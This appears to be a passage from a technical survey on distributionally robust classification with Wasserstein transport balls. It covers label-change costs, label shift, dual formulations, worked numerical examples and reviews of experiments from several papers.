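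A divergence ball contains only reweightings of the training examples. If every photograph in use is slightly brighter than every training photograph, the two collections have no image in common and their KL divergence is infinite. Their transport distance is small, because it can compare distributions that do not overlap, as Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) point out in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*. If κ is finite, a transport ball can even contain distributions that include a class absent from training, since the adversary may relabel examples of other classes. But the size of a label shift, measured by transport distance, depends on how different the classes are. A rise in complaints from 10% to 40% of messages has a KL divergence of 0.31 however customers word them, but its transport distance is larger if complaints look very different from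 other messages.

### The dual form

The adversary has a single budget, so the dual has a single price, λ per unit of transport cost. Once the adversary pays this price, the training examples no longer compete for the budget, and each becomes a separate problem. The worst-case risk is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{x,\,y}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|-\lambda\kappa\,\mathbf 1[y\neq y_i]\Big]\Big\}.$$

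Here sup is the least upper bound, which the adversary may approach without reaching. The search over x is hard for a neural network but has a simple solution for a linear classifier. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) derives this solution for two classes.

Label the classes +1 and −1, and let the classifier's score be θ·x. The margin of example i is a_i = y_i θ·x_i, and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−a_i)). Moving the features by one unit changes the score by at most ‖θ‖_*, the dual norm of θ. For ordinary Euclidean distance, this is simply the length of θ. The loss never changes faster than the score, so if λ is at least ‖θ‖_*, no move gains more than it costs. If λ is lower, the adversary can make an unlimited profit by moving an example ever farther in the wrong direction. The dual must therefore keep λ at or above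 ‖θ‖_*, and the only remaining choice for each example is whether to flip its label:

$$\min_{\theta,\ \lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big[\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\ \ \ell(x_i,-y_i;\theta)-\lambda\kappa\big]\Big\}.$$

The label-change cost reduces the loss at the flipped label in the objective. The whole problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the best θ and λ together.

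Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly the margin, because log(1 + e^a) − log(1 + e^(−a)) = a. The objective is therefore equal to

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i-\lambda\kappa)_+ .$$

The last term penalizes confidence because it grows with every margin above λκ. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as the user's trust in the training labels.

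The formula also shows how the adversary uses its budget. Flipping the label of example i raises the loss by a_i/κ per unit of budget, and moving its features raises the loss by at most ‖θ‖_*. A correctly classified example lies at a distance of a_i/‖θ‖_* from the decision boundary, so flipping its label is more effective only if it is more than κ from the boundary, which is true of the examples that the model classifies most confidently.

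Suppose there are four training examples with margins of 3, 2, 1 and −1, and ‖θ‖_* = 1. The average loss is 0.45. With a radius of 0.25, the worst case depends on κ as follows:

| Label-change cost κ | How the adversary spends its budget | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Moves features only | 0.70 |
| 2 | Flips half of the example with margin 3 | 0.83 |
| 1 | Flips all of that example | 1.20 |
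| 0.25 | Flips all three correct examples, then moves features | 2.01 |

At κ = 1, flipping one example in four has a transport cost of 0.25 and adds 0.75 to the average loss. Evaluating the dual at λ = 2 confirms this, with the three terms equal to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, extend the dual to other convex losses of the margin with a bounded slope, including the hinge loss of support vector machines. They also construct the worst distributions. The logistic loss is steepest for confidently wrong predictions, so the adversary does best by moving a tiny part of one example an enormous distance. Moving a thousandth of an example by a thousand units has the same transport cost as moving a whole example by one unit. If the features have a known range, such as the brightness of a pixel, the user can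 restrict the adversary to that range.

### Infinite and small label-change costs

If κ is infinite, the adversary can never afford to change a label. Every distribution in the ball then has the training class proportions, whatever the radius, and any label shift lies infinitely far away. The confidence penalty also disappears, the best λ is ‖θ‖_*, and the objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

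This is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, a standard remedy for overfitting. The strength of the penalty is the average distance by which the adversary may move the features. But each class still counts in the average loss in proportion to its share of the training data. The penalty can change the class risks, but it doesn't account for which class might become more common.

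The 2015 paper interprets an infinite κ as a belief that the features determine the label. This is too strong, because the adversary can still give two examples with different labels the same features. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues later described it more accurately as an assumption that the recorded labels are exact. They consider this untenable in most applications and suggest that a finite κ may be more satisfying.

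A small κ lets the adversary flip many labels even at a small radius, which can make the robust classifier uninformative. At a radius of κ/2, the adversary can flip the label on half the weight of every example, leaving each feature vector with both labels in equal parts. The lowest possible expected logistic loss is then log 2, and only predicting a probability of one half for each class achieves it. At any radius of κ/2 or more (0.05 when κ = 0.1), the robust solution is therefore to predict one half everywhere, even if the training data separate the classes perfectly.

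Confidence can disappear well before that point. In a simulation with ten features, 100 training examples and κ = 1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that the weights were already close to zero at a radius of 0.1. Frogner and colleagues saw the same effect on medical data and added bounds on the class proportions.

At smaller radii, a finite κ can improve ordinary accuracy. The 2015 paper compares logistic regression without a penalty, with the standard penalty (κ = ∞) and with κ = 1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and the CVaR of the logistic loss, both averaged over 100 trials.

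| Dataset | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: κ = ∞ | Accuracy: κ = 1 | CVaR: κ = ∞ | CVaR: κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

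Setting κ = 1 gave the best accuracy on every dataset, beating the standard penalty by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. On the first three datasets, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between trials. Tail losses improved more clearly on most datasets, as expected from a penalty on overconfidence. The first three datasets were split randomly into training and test sets, and the MNIST models were tested on MNIST's own test set. The experiment therefore supports using a finite κ to reduce overfitting, but it did not test robustness to changed class proportions.

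### The radius that label shift requires

A finite κ lets the class proportions change, so a large enough ball contains any given label shift. The required radius follows from the definition of the transport cost. The derivation below is a new calculation, not one from the cited papers.

Suppose a share m of the total probability moves from class 1 to class 2, while the features within each class keep their distribution. To produce this shift, the adversary must take examples with a total probability of m from class 1, change their labels and move their features until they look like class 2. Let D be the transport distance between the features of the two classes, which is the lowest average distance over which one class has to move to match the other. The required radius is then

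$$\varepsilon = m\,(D+\kappa).$$

No other way of making the shift has a lower transport cost. A standard duality theorem for transport distances gives a function g of the features that changes by at most one per unit of distance and is on average D higher in class 2 than in class 1. Adding κ to g for every example labelled as class 2 gives a new function, which no change to an example can raise by more than the change costs. The shift raises this function's average by m(D + κ), so it must cost at least that much.

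With D = 2, κ = 1 and m = 0.1, a ball that covers the shift has radius 0.3. The same radius also allows the adversary to relabel 30% of all examples in place, because each of those changes has a transport cost of 1.

Changing κ does not solve the problem. For the error rate, the adversary can turn a right answer into a wrong one by flipping the label, at a cost of κ, or by moving the features to the decision boundary. It picks the cheaper option. Suppose two equally common classes sit at −1 and +1, and the boundary is at 0. Label shift cannot cause a single error here. The next table shows what happens in a ball just large enough to contain a shift of m = 0.1:

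| Label-change cost κ | Radius needed | Share that can be relabelled in place | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 15% | 60% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 100% |

Suppose changing a label has transport cost κ and the two classes are a distance D apart. A low κ lets the adversary change many labels, but a high κ requires a radius so large that the adversary can move many examples across the decision boundary. The worst-case error is smallest when κ is D/2, and even then it is three times the share of examples that the label shift moves between classes. When the classes are equally common, a ball that covers a shift of one quarter always contains a distribution in which the features carry no information about the class. The adversary can produce such a distribution by flipping the labels of half the examples in each class if κ is at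 most D, or by moving one class onto the other if κ is higher.

Suppose the class risks in the three-class example are error rates, classes 1 and 3 are at a distance of 2, and κ = 1. A ball that contains a shift of 0.1 from class 1 to class 3 again has a radius of 0.3. That shift raises the risk from 0.115 to 0.150. The adversary can instead raise it to at least 0.415 by changing the labels of examples the classifier gets right. No label shift can raise the risk that far, because the largest class risk is 0.40. Relabelling adds 1 to the risk per unit of budget, while the label shift adds about 0.12. The adversary would therefore never choose the label shift, so training against this ball does little to prepare the classifier for one.

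A low κ also makes the worst-case error less useful for choosing between classifiers. If every correctly classified example is more than κ from the boundary, the worst-case error is the training error plus ε/κ, up to a maximum of 1. It then ranks classifiers by training error alone, as it does with the example-level divergence balls of Hu and colleagues.

Transport balls are better suited to wrong labels and moved features than to label shift, because these need only a small radius. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, the correctly labelled data lie within 0.05κ of the training data. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 units, the new readings lie within 0.1 of the old ones. Label shift needs a larger radius because the adversary has to move each converted example the whole distance from one class to another.

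Transport balls can also allow for the difference between a finite sample and its population, and the radius needed for this shrinks as data accumulate. In another simulation with κ = 1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues looked for the radius at which the worst-case loss was at least as high as the test loss in 95% of runs. It was about 0.2 with 10 training examples, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. The radius needed for a given label shift does not shrink, because more training data do not bring the classes closer together.

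### How later work sets the label-change cost

Research on fair classification often rules out label shift deliberately. In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a logistic regression that should treat two groups, such as men and women, alike. Their transport cost adds one penalty for changing the label and another for changing the group, and either may be infinite. They also require every combination of group and label to keep its training proportion, so the class proportions stay fixed at any κ. If the label penalty is finite, the adversary can still relabel examples, but it must offset each change with other changes.

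Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, fix the proportions for mathematical convenience. Their fairness criterion, equal opportunity, concerns the true positive rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier identifies. This rate is a ratio of two probabilities, and fixing the proportions makes it linear in the distribution and therefore much easier to bound. The constraint matters little for the fairness measure, because label shift leaves the true positive rate within each group unchanged, but the overall error rate does depend on the class proportions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their finite-sample guarantee fails unless the true proportions match those in training, and they offer a version without the constraint that takes more computation.

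Wang and colleagues' main model gives the label and the group an infinite cost, which they describe as absolute trust, so the proportions stay fixed. Its transport ball limits the cost of the most expensive change instead of the average cost. If a finite label-change cost is the only restriction on relabelling in such a ball, the adversary can flip no labels below a certain radius and all of them above it. They therefore add a cap on the share of examples whose label or group may change. The cap is easier to set than κ for a user who knows roughly how many labels are wrong, but it still limits relabelling and does not describe label shift.

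*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) recommends an infinite κ to users who are not interested in mislabelling. This is bad advice for a user who trusts the labels but expects the class proportions to change, because an infinite κ removes every such change from the ball.

A finite κ is still used where wrong labels are the main concern. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) study fault diagnosis in industrial equipment, where sensors are noisy and technicians at different sites label faults inconsistently. In their federated method, several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. To account for these errors, each site trains against its own transport ball with a finite κ. The sites also add random noise to the updates they share to protect individual records. Hernandez and colleagues report better results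 than other private federated methods in most of their tests, especially when the added noise was strong.

With more than two classes, the dual compares the loss at the recorded label with the loss at every other label, after subtracting the same penalty λκ from each of the others. The loss in this work is zero if the recorded class scores at least 1 higher than every other class. Otherwise it is the largest shortfall from that margin. Suppose three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the recorded label is the first, so the loss is 0. Changing the label to the second class raises the loss to 3, and changing it to the third raises it to 4. Both changes cost κ, so the adversary prefers the class with the lowest score. Technicians, however, are more likely to confuse faults that resemble each other. A separate cost for each pair of classes could reflect this, with low costs for common confusions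 and high costs for implausible labels.

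## Class-proportion constraints inside a transport ball

A transport ball large enough to contain a label shift also contains distributions with many wrong labels, and the adversary chooses those. Frogner and colleagues keep the ball but also require the adversary's distribution to match the features of a large set of unlabelled examples and to keep each class proportion within an interval. They aimed to learn from few labels, but the intervals also let a user specify which class proportions are plausible.

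### The ambiguity set and its dual

Let μ be the feature marginal, the distribution of the features alone, which the learner takes from the unlabelled examples. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that meets three conditions:

- Its transport distance from the n labelled examples is at most ε.
- Its features have distribution μ.
- The proportion of each class k lies between l_k and u_k.

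Label shift changes the feature marginal, so the unlabelled examples have to come from the setting in which the model will be used. If the bank took its unlabelled messages from before the outage, μ would contain too few complaints, and the set would exclude the real distribution.

To write down the adversary's problem, suppose for simplicity that the features take finitely many values. Let π_i(x,k) be the probability that the adversary moves from labelled example i to the features x and the class k. The worst-case risk is then

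$$\max_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,x,k}\pi_i(x,k)\,\ell(x,k;\theta)$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i,x,k}\pi_i(x,k)\,c\big((x,k),(x_i,y_i)\big)&\le\varepsilon, &\qquad \sum_{x,k}\pi_i(x,k)&=\tfrac1n\ \text{ for each } i,\\
\sum_{i,k}\pi_i(x,k)&=\mu(x)\ \text{ for each } x, & l_k\le\sum_{i,x}\pi_i(x,k)&\le u_k\ \text{ for each } k.
\end{aligned}$$

The dual has a price η for transport (λ in the previous section), a price β_i for each labelled example, and two prices for each class:

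$$\min_{\eta,\bar\lambda,\underline\lambda\ge 0,\ \beta}\Big\{\eta\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i+\sum_k\big(\bar\lambda_k u_k-\underline\lambda_k l_k\big)+\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{i,k}\ \ell(x,k;\theta)-\eta\,c\big((x,k),(x_i,y_i)\big)-\beta_i-\bar\lambda_k+\underline\lambda_k\Big]\Big\}.$$

The unlabelled data supply the new features here, so the adversary does not have to search for harmful ones, as it does in the dual of the plain transport ball. For each unlabelled x, it only chooses a labelled example i for x to come from and a class k, so the inner maximum is over nK options.

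The multiplier β_i keeps the weight of labelled example i at 1/n. If too many unlabelled examples would come from it, β_i rises until some of them come from other labelled examples. The class multipliers work as they do in the dual for interval bounds alone. In the adversary's objective, λ̄_k offsets part of the loss on class k when that class is at its upper bound, and λ̲_k adds to the loss when the class is at its lower bound. Neither adjustment applies when the class is strictly between its bounds.

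If the user knows the exact class proportions, the lower and upper bounds coincide. Only the difference λ_k = λ̄_k − λ̲_k then matters, and it may be positive or negative. If every interval is [0,1], the optimal class multipliers are zero and the class-proportion term disappears, leaving a transport ball with a fixed feature marginal.

Frogner and colleagues prove that the dual equals the worst-case risk for every θ if the set is not empty. Their theorem assumes finitely many classes and a compact feature space (for numerical features, a closed and bounded one). The loss and the transport cost must be upper semicontinuous, which allows jumps as long as the function takes the higher value at the jump. The cost must also be finite, and zero only between identical examples. The label-change cost κ can therefore be arbitrarily large but not infinite, which Frogner and colleagues consider a limitation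 of their proof. Label shift requires a finite κ anyway, because an infinite κ would fix the class proportions, and the intervals would then either have no effect or make the set empty.

### A worked example

The previous section had two equally common classes at −1 and +1, with the decision boundary at 0. Suppose class 2, at +1, makes up 60% of the examples at deployment. The classifier still gets every example right, and the smallest ball that contains the shifted distribution has radius 0.1 × (2 + κ). The next table gives the worst-case error in that ball when the user also knows the exact class proportions at deployment, the feature marginal at deployment, or both. The figures follow from the definition of the set and do not appear in the paper.

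| Label-change cost κ | Radius | Ball alone | With exact proportions | With feature marginal | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 100% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

When κ is low, knowing the class proportions does not help. At κ = 0.5, the adversary can relabel 30% of the examples from class 1 to class 2 and 20% from class 2 to class 1, which gives the required 40% and 60%. Knowing the feature marginal does help, because the adversary has to use 0.20 of its budget of 0.25 to move a tenth of the examples from −1 to +1. At κ = 8, the class proportions help more, because changing a tenth of the labels has a transport cost of 0.8, which leaves only 0.2 for causing errors.

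With both restrictions, the required changes use up the whole budget, yet the worst-case error is still 20% when the true error is zero. Label shift would move and relabel the same tenth of the examples. The adversary instead uses the same budget to move one tenth without relabelling it and relabel another tenth without moving it, so both groups have the wrong label for their features.

The dual confirms the figure for κ = 4. Set η = 0.5, let β_i be 0 for the labelled examples at −1 and 1 for those at +1, and let the class prices be λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = −1. The inner maximum is then 0 at both features, and the dual is

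$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1-1\times0.6=0.2 .$$

Because the multiplier is negative, the adversary gains by relabeling examples as class 2. Without it, the adversary would cause errors by moving examples across the boundary in both directions and would leave all labels unchanged, so class 2 would stay at 50%.

### Training with unlabelled batches

The learner can minimise the dual by stochastic gradient descent over the classifier and the multipliers together. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of unlabelled examples and, for each one, finds the labelled example i and the class k that give the largest value in the dual. It then takes a gradient step on the classifier as if k were the correct label, so the classifier trains on real features with labels the adversary chose.

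The same choices update the prices:

- η rises if the average transport cost in the batch is above ε, and falls if it is below.
- β_i rises if more than a share 1/n of the batch comes from labelled example i.
- λ̄_k rises if the share of the batch with label k is above u_k.
- λ̲_k rises if that share is below l_k.

After each step, the algorithm resets any negative η, λ̄_k or λ̲_k to zero. For logistic regression the whole problem is convex, so the method can approach the best classifier. For a neural network it may stop at a worse one, but the dual still gives an upper bound on that network's worst-case risk.

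The time per step grows in proportion to the number of labelled examples. With two classes, a batch of 100 requires 200,000 comparisons if there are 1,000 labelled examples, and 200 million if there are a million. In the smaller case, at most 100 of the 1,000 variables β_i can be matched to an example in each step, so any one batch provides little information about most of them. On a two-class version of Covertype, Frogner and colleagues measured 0.022 seconds per step on a Xeon E5-2690 processor and ran 100,000 steps, which takes about 37 minutes. They suggest parallel computation, or using the geometry of the transport cost to skip comparisons, but did not test either.

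If the radius ε is too small, no distribution meets all the conditions. In the example with κ = 4, this happens at any radius below 0.6. The dual objective is then unbounded below and keeps falling during training. Frogner and colleagues find the smallest usable radius by searching for the point at which the dual stops being negative, since the worst-case value of a non-negative loss cannot be below zero. Just below that radius, the objective falls slowly, so a user may have trouble telling an empty set from slow convergence.

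### Relabelling in both directions

The intervals limit only the net change in each class. Suppose κ = 1, ε = 0.3, and the feature marginal and class proportions are the same as in training. There is no label shift, so the risk should stay at its training value. But the adversary can relabel 15% of all examples in one direction and 15% in the other, at a transport cost of 0.3, without moving any features or changing any class's proportion.

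In the three-class example, with class risks now read as error rates, the adversary can relabel correctly classified examples as follows:

| Change of label | Share of all examples |
|---|---|
| Class 1 to class 2 | 0.10 |
| Class 1 to class 3 | 0.05 |
| Class 2 to class 1 | 0.10 |
| Class 3 to class 1 | 0.05 |

The proportions remain 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the risk rises from 0.115 to 0.415, just as in the plain ball.

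These restrictions also do not make the learner prefer the second classifier in the running example, whose class risks are more equal. If relabelling causes errors with the least transport, the second classifier's worst-case risk is its training risk of 0.135 plus 0.3, or 0.435. Training against this set would therefore keep the first classifier, as ordinary training does.

An adversary limited to label shift would have much less freedom. Suppose the distribution of features within each class were fixed as well. The feature marginal would then have to satisfy

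$$\mu(x)=\sum_k q_k\,p(x\mid k)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

If the class distributions are linearly independent, as Lecestre requires for estimating class proportions, at most one set of proportions solves this equation. The adversary could not choose among proportions, and the intervals would have no effect unless they excluded the solution. In the two-class example, a feature marginal of 40% at −1 and 60% at +1 gives q = (0.4, 0.6), and the error is zero instead of 20%.

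The intervals matter more when the classes are not linearly independent. Suppose the features of class 3 are an equal blend of those of classes 1 and 2, and μ is the same blend. The proportions could be (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) or (0, 0, 1). An upper bound of 0.2 on class 3 would exclude the last of these but allow the first two.

Frogner and colleagues' uncertainty set therefore mainly lets the adversary change the distribution within each class, which label shift leaves unchanged. This makes sense when there are too few labels to estimate those distributions well. With many labels, a learner can usually estimate the new class proportions instead.

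### Experiments with few labels

Frogner and colleagues first trained a robust logistic regression using a transport ball without added constraints, on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset, and varied the radius. The radius with the best test likelihood was about 1% of the distance from the labelled examples to the test data. As the radius grew, the classifier began giving every example a probability of one half well before the ball was large enough to contain the test data. Tuning the radius for accuracy therefore gives a ball that excludes the real distribution, so the robust guarantee does not apply.

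The main experiment used 14 other two-class datasets, with up to 1,000 labelled examples and 40 random samples of each size. Frogner and colleagues set κ = 1 and scaled each dataset so that every feature lay between −1 and 1. Changing a label therefore counted as much in the transport distance as moving one feature across half its range. They compared three ambiguity sets: the plain ball, the ball constrained by the feature marginal and the exact class proportions, and the ball constrained by the feature marginal and a 95% confidence interval for the proportions. They estimated this interval from the labelled sample, so it required no extra label information.

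The measure was the guaranteed likelihood, which is e raised to minus the worst-case logistic loss. A guarantee of 0.5 is vacuous, because a classifier can achieve it without data by always predicting a probability of 0.5. The ball without proportion constraints gave a vacuous guarantee on all but one of the 14 datasets, even with 1,000 labels. The guarantee eventually rose above 0.5 on all 14 with exact proportions, and on 11 with intervals. Even ordinary logistic regression performed poorly on the other three.

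These results show that the extra restrictions can make an empty guarantee useful, but not how much of the improvement comes from the class proportions, because the comparison has no version that restricts only the feature marginal. The intervals came from the same labels that the plain ball used, so much of the interval version's gain probably comes from the unlabelled features. Exact proportions clearly helped on the three datasets where the intervals failed.

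The test was also easier than real use. Frogner and colleagues set each radius to the smallest value for which the ball contained the full dataset, which a user without the true labels cannot do. They excluded datasets on which logistic regression with 100 examples could not reach a likelihood of 0.55. Some of the remaining datasets are small. Yeast, for example, has 1,484 examples, so a labelled sample of 1,000 contains two thirds of the data that served as the true distribution.

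Above all, the experiment did not induce label shift. The labelled examples were drawn at random from the full dataset, so their class proportions differed from the true ones only by chance. With 100 labels and two equally common classes, the standard deviation of that difference is about five percentage points. An interval estimated from training labels accounts for this sampling error, but not for a change in the class proportions themselves. If 100 of the bank's 1,000 labelled messages are complaints, the 95% interval for the proportion of complaints runs from about 8% to 12%, far below the 40% reached during the outage. For label shift, the user needs an interval from another source, such as an expert or data on earlier outages.

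Frogner and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the radius when the true one is unknown. In experiments with 100 labels and exact proportions, test likelihood hardly changed as they increased the radius beyond the smallest usable value, until the classifier's confidence suddenly collapsed. They therefore recommend the largest radius at which the classifier remains confident, which they call "as robust as possible". Requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled data often gave a ball that contained the full dataset, provided there were enough labels. But a classifier can be confident even when the ball doesn't contain the real distribution, so the most protection this classifier can offer may be less than the shift requires.

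### A guarantee computed from unlabelled data

If the real distribution is in the set, every choice of prices gives an upper bound on the true risk. Write Φ(x) for the inner maximum in the dual. The bound is then

$$\eta\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i+\sum_k\big(\bar\lambda_ku_k-\underline\lambda_kl_k\big)+\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[\Phi(x)] .$$

The learner knows every term except the last, and can estimate that one by averaging Φ over N unlabelled examples. The average may be too low by chance, so the bound needs a margin. If the values of Φ lie in a range of width B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about B√(1.5/N) for 95% confidence. With B = 2 and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.024. More unlabelled examples reduce it without requiring more labels.

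This calculation is valid only if the classifier and the dual variables do not depend on the N examples. In their 2019 preprint, Frogner and colleagues claimed that the sampled bound holds for all classifiers and dual variables at once. The 2021 journal version states it only for fixed ones. Training selects the classifier and the dual variables to minimise the dual objective. If it uses the same unlabelled examples as the bound, it will favour dual variables for which the sample average happens to be too low. There are many ways for this to happen because there is one dual variable for every labelled example.

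The two-class example shows how badly this can go wrong. Let κ = 1 and ε = 0.3, with 60% of the true features at +1 and no bounds on the class proportions. The optimal dual variables are η = 1, with β_i = 0 at −1 and β_i = 1 at +1, and the correct bound is 0.20. Suppose that 66 of 100 unlabelled examples are at +1. About one sample in eight has at least this many. With the dual variables fixed in advance, the estimate is 0.14. Adding the margin of 0.12 raises it to 0.26, which is above the correct bound.

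If the learner instead fits the multipliers to this sample, the adversary has to move 16% of the examples from −1 to +1, at a transport cost of 0.32. This exceeds the ball's radius, so the fitted set is empty and the supposed bound decreases without limit. Adding a fixed margin cannot make the bound valid, because the range of Φ grows with the multipliers.

The simplest remedy is to split the unlabelled data, fit the classifier and the dual variables on one part, and compute the bound on the other. Another option is to derive a margin that holds for all classifiers and dual variables at once, but this would require limits on the size of the dual variables.

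A related problem is that the set requires the features to match μ exactly, which assumes the unlabelled data has no noise. Frogner and colleagues suggest replacing the exact match with a second transport ball around the unlabelled features. They note that the adversary's problem would still be linear, but they don't know of a dual with finitely many variables for this version.

### Mixture weights with a transport ball in each group

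More recent methods separate the change in class proportions from the movement of features. They divide the data into groups, let the adversary choose the weight of each group, and place a transport ball around each group's own distribution. If the groups are the classes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \sum_k q_k\,\tilde R_k(\theta),$$

where R̃_k is the largest risk on class k over the transport ball around that class. Label shift no longer uses any of the transport budget, so the balls only need to be large enough for the changes expected within each class. In the two-class example, if no example may move as far as the boundary, the worst-case error is zero for every label shift.

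All the earlier limits on class proportions still apply when R̃_k replaces R_k. Suppose small changes in the features can raise the class risks in the three-class example from 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.08, 0.25 and 0.50. With the earlier interval bounds, the worst proportions are still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the worst-case risk rises from 0.165 to 0.215.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) defines a set of this form. Each group combines a class with another attribute, such as waterbirds photographed against land. The adversary can therefore change both the class proportions and how often each attribute occurs within a class. The general definition limits the group weights, but the tested method does not, so it minimises the risk of the worst group.

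Within each group, changing a label has infinite transport cost, so every example keeps its label. The ball limits how far any single example may move, and its radius is ε/√n_g for a group of n_g examples. A group of 100 therefore has ten times the radius of a group of 10,000, because a smaller sample represents its group less reliably.

Jo and colleagues measure distances between features in the network's last hidden layer instead of between images. Training moves each example one gradient step towards a higher loss in that layer and pulls it back if it has gone too far. It then increases the weights of groups with high losses and updates the network. Their theorem shows that searching freely in the hidden layer gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because the search may include points that don't correspond to any real image. But a single gradient step may miss the worst point, so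 the loss the algorithm minimises may not be an upper bound. The network can also weaken the adversary without changing any prediction, by scaling up the hidden features and scaling down the final layer's weights in proportion.

Jo and colleagues compared this method with Group DRO, which has no transport balls. They also changed the smallest group between training and testing. In Colored MNIST (CMNIST), they rotated that group's digits by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the group contained waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, it contained blond men without glasses in training and blond men with glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

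| Dataset | Group DRO: unchanged | Combined set: unchanged | Group DRO: changed | Combined set: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The transport balls made little difference when the examples within each group stayed the same. The balls helped most on the changed CelebA data, where worst-group accuracy rose by 12.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.1. The gain on CMNIST is less certain because Group DRO's result varied by about eight points between runs. Waterbirds looks easier after the change only because the original data contain mislabelled birds. With corrected labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the unchanged data and the combined set scored 95.1%. The results support adding transport balls when the examples within a class may change too, but they give little reason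 to do so for label shift alone.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use the same structure for data from several environments, such as hospitals. Their transport balls limit the average distance moved. For neural networks, they fix the transport penalty γ instead of enforcing the radius, and search for changes to each example that raise the loss by more than the resulting penalty. The exact dual for each group also includes γ times the group's radius, which the algorithm omits. The omission does not affect the group weights if all groups have the same radius, but otherwise the algorithm gives too little weight to groups with a large radius.

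*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also uses unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Its ambiguity set includes a transport ball around the unlabelled features, much like the noise-tolerant version that Frogner and colleagues suggested. To keep the problem tractable, the method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It trains several models of the label given the features and lets the adversary mix their predictions, without constraining the class proportions.

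This mixture may not contain a label shift. When all the training data come from one source, the method trains ten models on random samples of it, and these samples have nearly the same class proportions. Before the outage, all ten models would give the bank's ambiguous message a probability of about 50% of being a complaint. After the outage, the correct probability is 86%, which no mixture of these models could reach. Sources with different class proportions would give the adversary a wider choice.

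The method nevertheless did well on data with an extreme label shift. In one set of experiments, the training data contained three of the four Waterbirds groups and the test data contained only the fourth, waterbirds on land backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 48.4% with ordinary training to 87.3%. But all the test examples belong to one class, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. The experiment also used a few labelled examples from the test group to choose the radii, which could favour settings that predict that class more often. In a separate test that moved from house-number digits to MNIST, the method raised accuracy from 59.6% to 87.0% using only ten unlabelled MNIST images per class. Because that sample had equal numbers of each digit, the test mainly measured robustness to a change in the images.

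## Choosing the centre and size of the ambiguity set

An ambiguity set protects a classifier only if it contains the class proportions that occur in use, but a larger set usually lowers accuracy when the proportions stay the same as in training. In the earlier two-class threshold example, a classifier prepared for a class 2 proportion of u has a risk of q(1 − q) + (q − u)² when the real proportion is q. Class 2 makes up 10% of the training data. A learner who allows for at most 15% prepares for u = 0.15, and if class 2 then grows to 40%, the risk is 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the best classifier. A learner who allows for up to 50% prepares for u = 0.5, and the risk is 0.25 instead of 0.09 if the proportion stays at 10%.

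Ordinary validation data cannot be used to choose the radius, because they have the same label proportions as the training data and therefore favour a radius of zero. Frogner and colleagues choose the largest radius at which the classifier remains confident, but this does not measure how much robustness the classifier needs. A better choice requires extra information, such as a forecast of the new label proportions, unlabelled examples from where the classifier will be used, or a loss that the user is willing to accept.

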